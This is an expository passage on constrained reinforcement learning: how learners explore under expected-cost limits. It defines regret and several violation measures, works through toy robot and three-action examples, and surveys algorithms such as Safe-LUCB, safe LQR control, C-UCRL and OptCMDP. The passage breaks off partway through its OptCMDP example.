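# Exploring for safe policies in reinforcement learning: when it costs linear regret and how learners avoid it

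## Constrained decision problems, regret and constraint violation

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the learner, finds out by trial and error how to collect as much reward as possible. Often the learner must also meet other requirements. A self-driving car should arrive soon without leaving its lane, and a bidding program should win advertising auctions without running out of money. Constrained reinforcement learning treats such requirements as limits on expected cost. Its usual model is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), for which most of the literature cites Eitan Altman's 1999 book.

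The learner seldom knows the costs in advance, and discovers which policies break the limit partly by trying them. Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, remark that a learner which first explores at random to find the allowed policies can keep violations low but loses reward at a steady rate, while a learner that ignores the limit can keep its loss of reward low but accumulates violations at a steady rate. We need exact measures of lost reward and violation to assess that remark and the algorithms that avoid both problems.

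### The model

Take a delivery robot in a warehouse. It should deliver on time, and it should not bump into the shelving too often. In a CMDP, time comes in episodes of H steps, and one episode here is one delivery run. At each step the robot is in one of S states (its position, say) and takes one of A actions. It earns a reward between 0 and 1, incurs a cost between 0 and 1, and moves to a next state with probabilities that depend on the present state and the action. A policy π is a rule that assigns, for every state and step, a probability to each action. Write R(π) for the expected total reward of one episode under π and C(π) for the expected total cost, here the expected number of collisions. The problem is to

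maximise R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ α,

where the threshold α is the number of collisions per run that the warehouse will tolerate on average. A problem may have several constraints, each with its own cost and threshold.

The limit applies to an expectation, so a policy with C(π) = 0.4 satisfies a threshold of 0.4 even though the robot will hit something on some runs.

The learner knows the states, the actions, H and α, but not the transition probabilities or the expected rewards and costs. In each of T episodes, it picks a policy and observes rewards and costs only along the path it takes. In most work, each reward has a fixed distribution. Stradi and colleagues let the rewards change arbitrarily from one episode to the next, but the costs still have a fixed distribution.

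### Why the best policy is often random

Suppose a run has two steps and the robot must choose between two routes. The main aisle gives an expected reward of 1.5 and 0.8 expected collisions, while the back aisle gives a reward of 0.9 and 0.2 collisions. With α = 0.4, a robot that always takes the same route must take the back aisle and earns 0.9. A robot that takes the main aisle with probability p has 0.2 + 0.6p expected collisions, which reaches the threshold at p = 1/3. Its expected reward is then 0.9 + 0.6/3 = 1.1, the highest that any policy can achieve within the limit.

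In general, the best allowed policy lies exactly on the constraint, unless the limit makes no difference to the attainable reward. If it were strictly within the limit while some forbidden policy earned more, playing the forbidden policy on a small share of runs would raise the expected reward and still respect the limit, so it would not be the best allowed policy.

The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) works through an even smaller case, with two states, left and right, where only the first step counts. That step yields a reward and a second quantity, which must average at least 0. Moving from left to right yields 1 in reward and −1 in the second quantity, staying left yields 0 in both, and being in the right state yields 1 in both. If the start is the left state with probability 3/4, the post's formulas give a best policy that moves right with probability 1/3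 and earns an average reward of 0.5, compared with 0.25 for the only non-random policy that meets the constraint. The best probability of moving also depends on the probability of starting on the left, whereas an ordinary decision problem without constraints always has a single non-random policy that is best from every start.

Not much randomness is necessary, though. For problems with discounted rewards, *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* proves that M constraints require at most M more actions than a non-random policy uses. With one constraint, the robot has to choose randomly between two actions in at most one state. An operator may still dislike random choices, since they make a system harder to explain and to hold to account. Ruling them out can reduce the reward and also makes the problem computationally harder. The blog post shows that even deciding whether some non-random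 policy meets the constraints is NP-hard, so no efficient method is known.

### Occupancy measures and the linear program

Without constraints, the learner can compute the best policy backwards, from the last step to the first, by choosing the best action in each state separately. With a constraint this may fail, because how much risk is worth taking in one state depends on how much of the allowance the policy uses in the others. *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta, 2020) sets out the usual remedy, which is to work with how often the policy visits each state and takes each action there, instead of with action probabilities.

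The occupancy measure of a policy gives, for each step h, state s and action a, the probability q_h(s,a) that the robot is in s at step h and takes a there. Added up over the steps, these numbers are expected visit counts. Expected reward is then a plain weighted sum, R(π) = Σ q_h(s,a) r_h(s,a), and expected cost is C(π) = Σ q_h(s,a) c_h(s,a), where r and c stand for the mean reward and cost. Both are linear in q. The CMDP becomes a linear program, a kind of problem for which fast solvers exist: choose the numbers q_h(s,a) ≥ 0 that maximise Σ q_h(s,a) r_h(s,a), subject to

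- the cost limit, Σ q_h(s,a) c_h(s,a) ≤ α;
- the starting condition, that the visits at step 1 match the distribution of the initial state;
- conservation of flow, Σ_a q_h(s,a) = Σ_{s′,a′} p(s | s′,a′) q_{h−1}(s′,a′) for every later step, so that as much probability leaves a state as arrived in it.

The program has S × A × H unknowns. The learner converts its solution into a policy that takes action a in state s at step h with probability q_h(s,a) / Σ_b q_h(s,b). The robot's program has only two unknowns, q₁ for the main aisle and q₂ for the back aisle. It maximises 1.5q₁ + 0.9q₂ subject to 0.8q₁ + 0.2q₂ ≤ 0.4 and q₁ + q₂ = 1, and the solution is q₁ = 1/3.

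Linearity also makes policy mixtures easy to handle. A policy mixture draws one of two policies at the start of an episode and follows it for all H steps. If it draws one policy with probability λ and the other with probability 1 − λ, its occupancy measure, rewards and costs are the averages of the two policies' values, weighted by those probabilities. *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (Zuo and Stradi, 2026) relies on this property, which does not hold if the learner draws a new policy at every step. Suppose an episode has two steps and the robot collides only if it turns left at both. One policy always turns left and the other always turns right. Choosing between them with a fair coin at the start leads to a collision in half of the episodes, while flipping the coin at each step leads to one in a quarter of them.

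### Regret

Regret is the reward the learner gives up over T episodes by not playing the best allowed policy π⋆ from the beginning. If π_t is the policy of episode t,

Regret = Σ_t (R(π⋆) − R(π_t)).

The formula compares expected rewards, so good or bad luck within a run does not count. When rewards change arbitrarily, π⋆ is the single allowed policy that does best in hindsight over all T episodes.

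Regret can be negative when a learner violates the constraint. A robot that takes the main aisle on every run earns 1.5 per run, while the best allowed policy earns 1.1, so its regret after 1,000 runs is −400. Efroni and colleagues point this out, and for two of their algorithms they instead bound the sum of max{0, R(π⋆) − R(π_t)}, so that extra reward from violating the constraint in one episode cannot offset a loss in another. With either measure, a regret figure means little without a violation figure.

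### Four standards of violation

The mildest measure is soft violation, the total excess over the threshold with safe episodes offsetting unsafe ones:

Soft violation = max{0, Σ_t (C(π_t) − α)}.

It suits budget limits, such as those on energy or money, where a saving today offsets an overrun tomorrow. It is also what the basic guarantees for primal-dual methods cover. These methods penalize cost with a weight that they adjust as they learn.

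Collisions are different, since a careful run does not repair a damaged shelf. Zuo, Wang and He (2026), in *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs*, give the examples of power grids, where every overload adds to the wear, and automated anaesthesia, where a few severe breaches can do irreversible harm. For such cases researchers use hard violation, which adds up the excess of each unsafe episode and gives no credit for safe ones:

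Hard violation = Σ_t max{0, C(π_t) − α}.

With several constraints, both measures refer to the constraint with the largest total.

Hard violation still concerns the expected total of a whole episode. Xiong, Du and Huang (2023), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints*, put a limit on each single step and follow the path that the learner really takes. If c_{t,h} is the mean cost of the state it visits at step h of episode t, and α_step is the limit for one step,

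Step-wise violation = Σ_t Σ_h max{0, c_{t,h} − α_step}.

A dangerous step now counts in full, even if the rest of the run is harmless and even if the policy rarely leads there.

Zero violation is a condition, not an amount. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) defines it as requiring that, with probability at least 1 − δ, C(π_t) ≤ α in every episode t from 1 to T. The learner's designer chooses δ, a small number such as 0.05. A learner that meets the condition can still have collisions, because the condition limits only their expected number.

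Four runs of the robot show how much the standards differ. Suppose the main aisle's 0.8 expected collisions consist of 0.7 at the first step and 0.1 at the second, and the back aisle has 0.1 expected collisions at each step. The limits are α = 0.4 per run and α_step = 0.2 per step. In the fourth run, the robot plays the best random policy, and the draw sends it down the main aisle.

| Episode | Policy | Regret | Expected cost minus α | Step-wise excess |
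|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Main aisle | −0.4 | +0.4 | 0.5 |
| 2 | Back aisle | +0.2 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 3 | Back aisle | +0.2 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 4 | Random, main aisle drawn | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Total | | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |

The robot's regret and soft violation are both zero, so it behaved perfectly by those two measures. Its hard violation is 0.4, all from the first episode, which also makes it fail the zero standard. Its step-wise violation is 1.0. Half of that comes from the fourth episode, even though the policy was within its expected-cost limit. The first episode adds 0.5 rather than 0.4 because the calm second step no longer offsets the bad first one.

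If the robot repeated these four episodes forever, regret and soft violation would return to zero after every fourth run, while hard violation would grow by 0.1 per run. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (Müller, Alatur and colleagues, 2024) describes the same effect with a learner that is unsafe in every second episode and still has zero regret, and reports that practitioners see primal-dual methods oscillate in this way. *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that slow growth of hard violation guarantees slow growth of soft violation, but hard violation can grow in proportion to the number of episodes even when soft violation is zero.

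Changing the safety standard can also change the benchmark for regret. Xiong and colleagues compare the learner with the best policy that never enters an unsafe state. In the robot example, that policy takes the back aisle and earns 0.9, because the main aisle breaks the step limit whenever the robot uses it. Regret figures from the step-wise setting therefore have a different benchmark from those in the other settings.

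The names vary from paper to paper. Müller and colleagues write "weak" and "strong" where Zhou and colleagues write "soft" and "hard". Stradi and colleagues use "hard constraints" for three different goals, one of which is zero violation.

### Confidence intervals, optimism and pessimism

The learner estimates an unknown cost by averaging what it has observed. After n visits to a state in which it took a given action, the true mean lies within a distance ξ of that average with high probability, and ξ shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Stradi and colleagues use

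ξ = min{1, √(4 ln(T·S·A·m/δ) / n)},

where m is the number of constraints. The logarithm is there so that all the intervals, for every state, action and episode, hold at once with probability at least 1 − δ. For T = 1,000,000, ten states, two actions, one constraint and δ = 0.05, the width is about 0.89 after 100 visits, 0.089 after 10,000 and 0.0089 after 1,000,000. Ten times the precision takes a hundred times the data. The transition probabilities have similar intervals.

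How a learner explores depends on which value in such an interval it uses. An optimistic estimate takes the favourable end, which is high for rewards and low for costs. A pessimistic estimate of a cost takes the upper end. Suppose the robot's estimate for some route is 0.3 collisions, with an interval of 0.15 either way, and the threshold is 0.4. The route passes under the optimistic estimate of 0.15 but fails under the pessimistic estimate of 0.45. After four times as many visits, the interval is half as wide and the pessimistic estimate is 0.375, so the route passes under both estimates.

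As long as the intervals hold, a learner that is optimistic about costs never rules out a safe policy, so the best safe policy remains a candidate. Some of the other candidates are unsafe, and the learner finds this out by playing them. A learner that is pessimistic about costs plays only policies that the data have already shown to be safe. At the start, it may have nothing to play, because there are no data and every upper bound is at its maximum. Liu and colleagues give the learner one safe policy to start with, and combine pessimism about costs with optimism about rewards so that it still explores policies it knows little about.

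### Slater's condition and the two margins

A safe policy is useful to a learner mainly for its room to spare. Slater's condition is the assumption that some policy satisfies every constraint strictly, with C(π) < α. The Slater margin ρ is the largest room that any policy has:

ρ = max over π of (α − C(π)).

With several constraints, the margin of a policy is its room on whichever constraint is tightest. (Efroni and colleagues use the letter ρ for another quantity, a ratio of lost reward to margin.)

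Slater's condition does not require the learner to know such a policy. If the learner does know one, and β is a guaranteed upper bound on its expected cost, then the initial margin d = α − β is the slack the learner can rely on. Zuo and Stradi note that 0 < d ≤ ρ ≤ H.

The two margins can differ widely. Suppose the warehouse has so far sent its robot down the main aisle on one run in four, and knows from its records that this known safe policy leads to 0.2 + 0.6/4 = 0.35 expected collisions. Then d = 0.4 − 0.35 = 0.05. The safest policy is to use the back aisle every time, which gives ρ = 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2, four times as large as d. The learner does not know this at the outset. The margins would differ by the same amount if the warehouse used the back aisle on every run but could guarantee only that expected collisions were at most 0.35.

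### Rates of growth

Theorems about these learners state how fast regret and violation grow with T. Growth in proportion to T, or linear growth, means that the average loss per episode never vanishes. Anything slower is sublinear, and the average tends to zero. Three rates recur:

| Growth | Total at T = 1,000,000 | Average per episode | Average at T = 1,000,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | 1,000,000 | 1 | 1 |
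| T^(2/3) | 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| √T | 1,000 | 0.001 | about 0.00003 |

The rate √T comes from the confidence intervals. If the error in episode t is about 1/√t, the errors over T episodes add up to about 2√T, which is 2,000 for a million episodes. Lower bounds by Xiong and colleagues show that no learner in the step-wise setting can do better than order √T regret in the worst case.

The rates leave out constant factors, which depend on S, A and H and, for learners that start from a known safe policy, often on the margin. Several of the regret bounds that Zuo and Stradi compare have a leading term of order √T/d. With the robot's d of 0.05, this is 20√T, or 20,000 after a million episodes, while T^(2/3) with no constant factor is 10,000. The √T/d term becomes the smaller of the two only after 64 million episodes.

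## Exploring first and optimising afterwards

Stradi and colleagues remark that a learner which explores at random first gets low violations in exchange for linear regret. They make this remark in passing, to explain why the problem needs a new algorithm, and do not prove it. The proofs in their appendix concern their own algorithms and a lower bound. They also do not specify how long the learner explores, how it picks actions while exploring, or what it does with the data afterwards, and whether regret is linear depends on these choices.

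### A problem with three actions

The following example problem was made up for this report. It has one state, three actions and one step per episode, so a policy is a probability for each action.

| Action | Expected reward | Expected cost | Does the learner know these figures? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Work | 1 | 0.8 | No |
| Decoy | 0 | 1 | No |

The threshold is α = 0.5, and there are T = 1,000,000 episodes. A policy that plays Work with probability p and Idle otherwise has an expected reward of p and an expected cost of 0.8p. The threshold therefore allows p up to 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, so the best allowed policy earns 0.625 per episode. Idle is the known safe policy. Its initial margin d is 0.5, which is also the Slater margin because no policy has a cost below 0.

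A learner that ignores the constraint soon plays Work all the time. If it does so from the start, each episode it earns 1 and exceeds the threshold by 0.3. Its total regret is −375,000 and its total violation is 300,000, so the other half of the remark, about learners that ignore the constraint, holds here. It would not hold if Work had a cost of 0.4, because the best unconstrained policy would then satisfy the constraint.

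Now take a learner that explores first. For n episodes it chooses among the three actions with equal probability. This policy has an expected cost of (0 + 0.8 + 1)/3 = 0.6, which is 0.1 over the threshold, and an expected reward of 1/3, which is 0.292 less than the best allowed policy earns. At the end, the learner has about N = n/3 observations of Work. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent observations is likely to stray from the true mean, gives the confidence interval a half-width of

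ξ = √(ln(2/δ) / (2N)).

With δ = 0.01, the interval contains the true cost with probability at least 99%. For simplicity, suppose the observed average cost is exactly 0.8. The learner then commits permanently to the best mixture that satisfies the constraint under the pessimistic estimate. This mixture plays Work with probability 0.5/(0.8 + ξ).

With n = 300, there are 100 observations of Work and ξ is 0.163. The learner commits to playing Work with probability 0.519 instead of 0.625, and loses 0.106 in each of the 999,700 remaining episodes. Its regret is about 106,000 and its hard violation is 30. If T doubles, regret doubles to about 211,000, while violation remains 30. This is the behaviour that Stradi and colleagues describe.

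The picture changes with a longer exploration phase:

| Exploring episodes n | Half-width ξ | Probability of Work afterwards | Regret while exploring | Regret afterwards | Total regret | Hard violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.163 | 0.519 | 100 | 105,600 | 105,700 | 30 |
| 10,000 | 0.028 | 0.604 | 2,900 | 21,100 | 24,000 | 1,000 |
| 24,000 | 0.018 | 0.611 | 7,000 | 13,600 | 20,600 | 2,400 |
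| 100,000 | 0.009 | 0.618 | 29,200 | 6,200 | 35,400 | 10,000 |

For a million episodes, it is best to explore for about 24,000 of them. Exploring for longer adds more regret than the extra precision saves. For eight million episodes, the best n is about 97,000, which gives a total regret of about 83,600. An eightfold increase in T therefore raises regret only about fourfold, and the average loss per episode falls from 0.021 to 0.010. Violation also grows about fourfold, to 9,700. Regret and violation are both sublinear in T, even though the learner still explores first and optimises afterwards.

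### Why the total grows as T^(2/3)

The fourfold increase follows from a calculation that applies to any problem with one state, one step per episode, rewards and costs between 0 and 1, and a known safe policy with initial margin d. Exploration adds at most n to the regret. Afterwards, every interval has a half-width of at most b/√n, where b combines the number of actions and the logarithm.

The best allowed policy π⋆ may cost exactly α. Its pessimistic estimate can be as high as α + 2b/√n, since the observed average may be too high by one half-width and the learner adds another. The learner may therefore have to reject π⋆. But it can dilute π⋆ with the known safe policy. If it plays the known safe policy with probability λ and π⋆ otherwise, the pessimistic estimate of the mixture's cost is at most

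λ(α − d) + (1 − λ)(α + 2b/√n).

This equals α when λ = (2b/√n) / (d + 2b/√n), which is less than 2b/(d√n). So at least one policy passes the test and gives up no more than a fraction 2b/(d√n) of an episode's reward. The learner picks the policy that looks best among those that pass, and errors in its reward estimates add another loss of order 1/√n. Over all T episodes,

Regret ≤ n + B·T/(d√n)

for some constant B. The first term grows with n and the second shrinks. Setting the derivative to zero gives n = (B·T/(2d))^(2/3). At this value the second term is exactly twice the first, so the total is 3n, which is of order (T/d)^(2/3). In the three-action problem, exploration accounts for 7,000 of the 20,600, close to the predicted third.

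With probability 1 − δ the committed policy is safe, so only the n exploring episodes can add to the violation. Each exceeds the threshold by at most 1, so the total violation is at most n, which with the tuned n is also of order T^(2/3). With more states and steps, the same calculation gives bounds with additional factors of S, A and H, provided that exploration reaches the relevant states often enough.

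The choice of n depends on T. If T is not known in advance, the learner can work in blocks that double in length, exploring for the first L^(2/3) episodes of a block of length L. The regret bounds of the blocks form a geometric series whose sum is at most about 2.7 times the bound for the last block, so the rate remains T^(2/3).

A separate exploration phase therefore does not by itself make regret linear. In the long run it still leads to more regret than necessary, because T^(2/3) grows faster than the √T that learners can reach by updating their estimates throughout.

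### What does make regret linear

The row for n = 300 shows the simplest cause of linear regret, a data set of fixed size. The learner's uncertainty stops shrinking, and so does the safety allowance it subtracts from the use of Work. With 3,000 exploring episodes instead of 300, the slope would be lower, but regret would still rise in proportion to T. To avoid this, n must increase with T.

Exploring at a constant rate has the same effect for the opposite reason. Suppose the learner explores uniformly in 1% of episodes, forever. It loses 0.292 in each of them, or about 2,900 per million episodes, however precisely it already knows the costs. This loss is small at T = 1,000,000, but it doubles whenever T doubles. Hard violation also grows linearly, by 1,000 per million episodes, unless the learner chooses an exploration policy that respects the limit.

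A missing margin is harder to fix. Suppose Idle still earns nothing but has a known cost of exactly 0.5, and Work also costs 0.5. Always playing Work is then allowed, and earns 1 per episode. But however many observations the learner makes, its pessimistic estimate of Work's cost stays above 0.5, except in the rare case of a misleading sample. Idle has no slack to offset the difference, so the learner cannot justify playing Work even occasionally. It keeps playing Idle and earns 1 less per episode than it could. This is the case d = 0 in the bound above, where the second term is infinite.

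Pessimism about costs causes the problem here, and a learner needs it only if it must not violate the limit after exploring. A learner that instead commits to the best policy under optimistic estimates plays Work. In general, such a learner can exceed the threshold by up to two half-widths per episode, which adds a term of order T/√n to its violation. With n of order T^(2/3), regret and violation are both of order T^(2/3), and the learner needs no margin.

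Changing rewards are another cause of linear regret, and they matter because Stradi and colleagues allow them. Suppose the learner explores for 10,000 episodes, after which Work gives a reward of 0 and Decoy gives 1. The committed learner keeps playing Work and gets no reward in the remaining 990,000 episodes. The best allowed policy in hindsight plays Decoy half the time and collects 495,000 in total, so regret is about 492,000. This regret is linear however well the learner has estimated the costs.

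But the costs in their setting do have a fixed distribution, so the learner can use the exploration phase just to find out which policies are allowed, and then run a method for changing rewards on that set. Stradi and colleagues list an earlier algorithm with regret of order √T for changing rewards without constraints. If a method with this rate handles the second phase, the total regret is again of order T^(2/3). So even in their setting, linear regret comes from committing to one policy, not from exploring first.

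The last cause appears only when episodes have many steps. Suppose the robot is in a corridor and has A = 2 actions at each of H = 20 steps. One action moves it forward, and the other sends it into a dead end for the rest of the episode. The only reward, of 1, is at the far end, and the robot must move forward at all 20 steps to collect it and to observe the cost there. If it chooses at random, it gets there on average once in 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 episodes. It has a 39% chance of never getting there in a million episodes, and it would need about 105 million to observe the far end 100 times. Until it has those observations, it misses almost all of the available reward in every episode.

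2²⁰ is a constant, so regret becomes sublinear once T is far larger. But each further step doubles the waiting time, and with 40 steps it exceeds a trillion episodes. The wait is this long because the robot chooses at random. A robot that remembers where it has been, and tries an untested action at the furthest point it has reached, needs at most 21 episodes to cross the 20-step corridor. It makes at most one wrong turn at each step, then crosses in the last episode.

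### Exploring inside the limit: Safe-LUCB

Uniform exploration breaks the limit in every exploring episode of the three-action problem, but the learner could avoid this by playing Idle half of the time. Idle costs 0 and no action can cost more than 1, so such a policy costs at most 0.5, whatever the other two actions cost. Suppose the learner explores with probabilities of 1/2 for Idle and 1/4 each for Work and Decoy. In 24,000 episodes it collects 6,000 observations of Work instead of 8,000, and its total regret rises from 20,600 to about 24,600. However, with probability at least 99%, the expected cost stays within the limit in every episode.

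The Safe-LUCB algorithm in *Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints* (Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis, 2019) uses the same idea. A bandit is a decision problem with one state and one step per episode, like the three-action problem. In a linear bandit, each action is a vector x of features, and its expected reward is a linear function of x with an unknown coefficient vector μ. Amani and colleagues add the safety limit μᵀBx ≤ c, where the learner knows the matrix B and the number c > 0. The learner never observes μᵀBx and has to infer it from the rewards, which depend on μ. Every action must satisfy the limit with high probability.

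At the start, the learner knows only that μ has length at most S_μ. Any action with ‖Bx‖ ≤ c/S_μ meets the limit for every such μ, so the learner draws its actions at random from this small set for T′ rounds. The learner does not need to be given a safe policy, because the zero vector serves the same purpose as Idle: its constraint value is 0 for any μ, which leaves a margin of c.

In the second phase, the learner estimates μ by least squares and computes a confidence region around the estimate. It considers only actions that are safe for every vector in the region, and plays the one with the highest optimistic reward. It updates the region after every round, so its uncertainty keeps shrinking after the exploration phase.

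Amani and colleagues split the loss in the second phase into two parts. The first is the usual loss from not knowing the rewards, which adds up to order √T. The second, which they call "the regret of safety", arises because the best action may still lie outside the admitted set, in which case the learner has to choose a more cautious one. They bound this part by order T/(c√T′), up to logarithms. This is the second term of the calculation above, with c as the margin and T′ as the length of exploration. They set T′ to order T^(2/3), which makes the regret order T^(2/3) as well, up to a logarithm.

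They prove a better rate for problems with a positive safety gap Δ, the amount by which the best safe action stays below the limit. Once the errors are smaller than this gap, the best action is in the admitted set and stays there. Exploration then needs only on the order of log T/Δ² rounds, and total regret is of order √T, again up to a logarithm. Halving the gap makes the exploration phase about four times as long. The learner must know Δ, or at least a positive lower bound on it, to decide when to stop exploring.

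The gap Δ differs from the margin d, which belongs to the known safe policy. In the three-action problem d is 0.5, but Δ is 0 because the best mixture uses the whole allowance. Δ is also 0 in any other problem where the learner may mix actions freely and the limit reduces the attainable reward. The √T result needs a positive gap, so with free mixing it covers only problems where the best action would be the same without the limit. With a finite list of actions and no mixing, the gap can be positive even if the limit reduces the attainable reward. If the warehouse robot had to take the same aisle on every run, it would choose the back aisle, and its gap would be 0.2.

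Amani and colleagues propose a variant, GSLUCB, for learners that do not know the gap Δ. While exploring, it keeps computing a lower confidence bound on Δ, and it stops once it has explored for as long as that bound requires. They do not prove a separate rate for it, and in the worst case it explores for as long as the T^(2/3) version. In their simulations with a finite number of actions and a positive gap, it improved on the version that assumes Δ = 0. They also ran Safe-LUCB without any exploration phase on one problem, and its regret was much worse. They left open whether another algorithm could beat T^(2/3) when the gap is zero.

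### Controlling a machine with unknown dynamics

In a bandit, each round starts afresh, but a machine in continuous operation never returns to its starting state, so a mistake now may lead to a safety violation later. *Safe Adaptive Learning-based Control for Constrained Linear Quadratic Regulators with Regret Guarantees* (Li, Das and colleagues, 2021) studies exploration under these conditions. Its example is a drone that must hover near a target in the wind while using as little battery power as possible.

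At time t, the machine's state is x_t and the learner chooses a control u_t, both vectors. The next state is x_{t+1} = Ax_t + Bu_t + w_t, where w_t is a bounded random disturbance. The learner does not know the matrices A and B. It minimises a quadratic function of the states and controls, which must satisfy linear constraints at every time step, whatever the disturbances. T now counts time steps of a single run. The benchmark for regret is the best safe policy of the form u_t = −Kx_t, with a fixed matrix K.

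The learner starts with a set of possible models that contains the true one. The set must be small enough for a single controller to stabilise every model in it, and some linear policy must satisfy the limits with a margin. These assumptions replace the known safe policy.

The run is divided into blocks, each twice as long as the one before. In each block the learner first explores for a number of steps equal to the 2/3 power of the block's length. While exploring, it follows the best policy that is safe for every model it still considers possible, and adds a little random noise of constant strength to the controls so that it can learn how the machine responds. Then it estimates the model again, computes a new policy, and follows this one without noise until the end of the block. It uses tighter limits in its calculations to leave room for the noise and for errors in the model. Over T steps,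 regret is of order T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors.

The state still reflects the earlier controls after a policy switch, so an abrupt change can also push it over a limit, even if each policy would be safe when followed from the beginning. Li and colleagues therefore change the policy in small steps. If the straight path between the old and new policies leaves the region that the learner has shown to be safe, the learner goes through an intermediate policy that is safe under both the old and the new estimates.

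In this setting, separating the phases improves the regret bound. Without constraints, adaptive controllers usually add noise throughout the run and reduce its strength over time. Li and colleagues work out what happens if their learner does the same. With noise of strength η over T steps, the model error is of order 1/(η√T), and the loss per step is at most of order η plus this error. This bound is smallest when η is of order T^(−1/4), which gives a total loss of order T^(3/4). With separate phases, the learner adds strong noise for only T^(2/3) steps, which gives a loss of order T^(2/3). Its model error is then of order T^(−1/3), which adds a loss of order T^(2/3) over the whole run. For T = 1,000,000, with all constants set to 1, the totals are about 63,000 with continuous noise and 20,000 with separate phases.

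These are upper bounds, so they do not prove that continuous noise performs worse in practice. Li and colleagues also had no lower bound showing that safety makes T^(2/3) unavoidable. The best rate for the unconstrained problem is √T, and Schiffer and Janson (2025) have since reached it for some constrained problems of this kind.

### Returning to the baseline: C-UCRL

The exploration phase can be split up and spread over the whole run, as Zheng and Ratliff (2020) do in *Constrained Upper Confidence Reinforcement Learning*. Their algorithm, C-UCRL, is for CMDPs with several states in which the learner knows the transition probabilities but not the rewards and costs. Their example is a Mars rover that has a model of how it moves but no map of which places are dangerous. The run has no restarts, and the limit applies to the long-run average cost per step.

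C-UCRL needs a safe baseline policy that visits every state and takes every action there with some minimum frequency. The k-th block of the run lasts kh steps, for a fixed h. The learner follows the baseline for the first h steps, then updates its estimates with all its data and solves the linear program for occupancy measures, using optimistic rewards and pessimistic costs. It follows the resulting policy for the remaining (k − 1)h steps. This policy satisfies the limit as long as the confidence intervals contain the true values.

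The baseline takes up the whole first block, half of the second and 1% of the hundredth. With h = 50, a run of a million steps has about 200 blocks, and the learner spends about 10,000 steps on the baseline. In general, the number of baseline steps is of order √T. Exploration never ends, but its share of the steps tends to zero, so it avoids the linear regret that exploration at a constant rate causes.

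Zheng and Ratliff prove regret of order T^(3/4), up to a logarithmic factor. After k blocks, the baseline alone has produced on the order of k observations of every state and action, so the errors are of order 1/√k. The computed policy of block k runs for about kh steps and loses at most order √k in total. Over K blocks, these losses add up to order K^(3/2), which is order T^(3/4) because K is of order √T. The general bound from the three-action problem gives the same result, since its term T/√n equals T^(3/4) when n = √T.

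By that calculation, C-UCRL explores too little to get the best bound. If the computed policy ran for only about h√k steps in block k, a run of T steps would have on the order of T^(2/3) blocks. The baseline and the computed policies would then each contribute regret of order T^(2/3). C-UCRL's actual regret may also be lower than T^(3/4), because the learner uses all its observations and the proof is based only on those from the baseline.

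The guarantee also depends on h, because the baseline has to run long enough in each block to visit all states about as often as it would in the long run. The last step of the proof needs h to be large relative to the time the process takes to settle down, but the theorem's condition on δ and h, as printed, has its inequality the wrong way round. After the first h steps, the pessimistic estimates may still be so high that no policy passes the test and the linear program has no solution. Zheng and Ratliff's practical remedy is to continue with the baseline until the baseline itself passes.

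They tested the algorithm on a simulated bandit with two actions, where the first action has a higher reward but its cost exceeds the limit. The best policy within the limit plays the first action with probability 0.75, and the baseline plays each action half of the time. The average share of the first action never exceeded 0.75.

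## Playing policies that may still be safe: SV-OPS

A learner that commits only to policies it has shown to be safe needs data first, which the learners in the previous section got from an exploration phase or a safe baseline. A learner can instead play any policy that the data have not yet shown to be unsafe. It then earns reward from the first episode and collects cost data on the policies it would use if they were safe. This approach allows violations, since some of these policies may break the limit, but it needs no known safe policy and no margin.

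### OptCMDP

Efroni and colleagues brought this idea from bandits to CMDPs in 2020 with the OptCMDP algorithm, which assumes that rewards and costs have fixed distributions. Before each episode, the learner updates its averages and confidence intervals for rewards, costs and transition probabilities. It then looks for the policy with the highest optimistic reward among those whose optimistic cost is at most α. It is optimistic about transitions too, using the probabilities within the intervals that allow the highest reward within the cost limit.

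For this procedure to work, the best safe policy must pass the cost test in every episode, and the learner must never underestimate a policy's reward. If both hold, the estimated reward of the policy it picks is at least the true reward of the best safe policy. Any shortfall in reward then comes from an overestimate, which shrinks as the learner collects data.

The search is harder than the linear program for a known CMDP, because the learner now chooses both the policy and the transition probabilities, and the program would contain products of the two. Efroni and colleagues avoid this with the unknowns z_h(s,a,s′), the probability that the robot is in state s at step h, takes action a and moves on to s′. If p̂ is the estimated probability of that move and β the half-width of its interval, the upper limit becomes

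z_h(s,a,s′) ≤ (p̂ + β) Σ_y z_h(s,a,y),

which is linear in z, and the lower limit has the same form. The price is a larger program. With 100 states, 4 actions and 20 steps, it has 800,000 unknowns instead of 8,000. A variant, OptCMDP-bonus, returns to the smaller size by using the estimated transition probabilities as they are and making a larger optimistic correction to rewards and costs.

For OptCMDP, regret and hard violation are each of order

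√(S·𝒩·H⁴·T) + (√𝒩 + H)·H²·S·A,

up to logarithms, where 𝒩 stands for the number of non-zero transition probabilities. The regret here is the stricter kind, in which good episodes do not offset bad ones. The T-dependent term has no separate factor for the number of actions, but it must depend on that number in some way, since no learner can guarantee less than order √(AT) regret in a bandit with A actions. The variant has the same leading term and a larger constant one.

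### The rule in the three-action problem

In the three-action problem, suppose for simplicity that the learner knows the rewards and that its average for the cost of Work is always exactly 0.8. Its optimistic estimate is then 0.8 − ξ. It plays Work with probability

p = 0.5 / (0.8 − ξ), or 1 if this exceeds 1,

and Idle otherwise. The interval now has to hold in all million episodes, not just at the end of an exploration phase, so the learner divides its error probability δ = 0.01 equally among them. After N observations of Work, the half-width is

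ξ = √(ln(2T/δ) / (2N)) ≈ 3.09/√N.

For the first 106 episodes, ξ is above 0.3. Work passes the test on its own, and the learner plays it every time. After that, the probability falls towards the correct value of 0.625:

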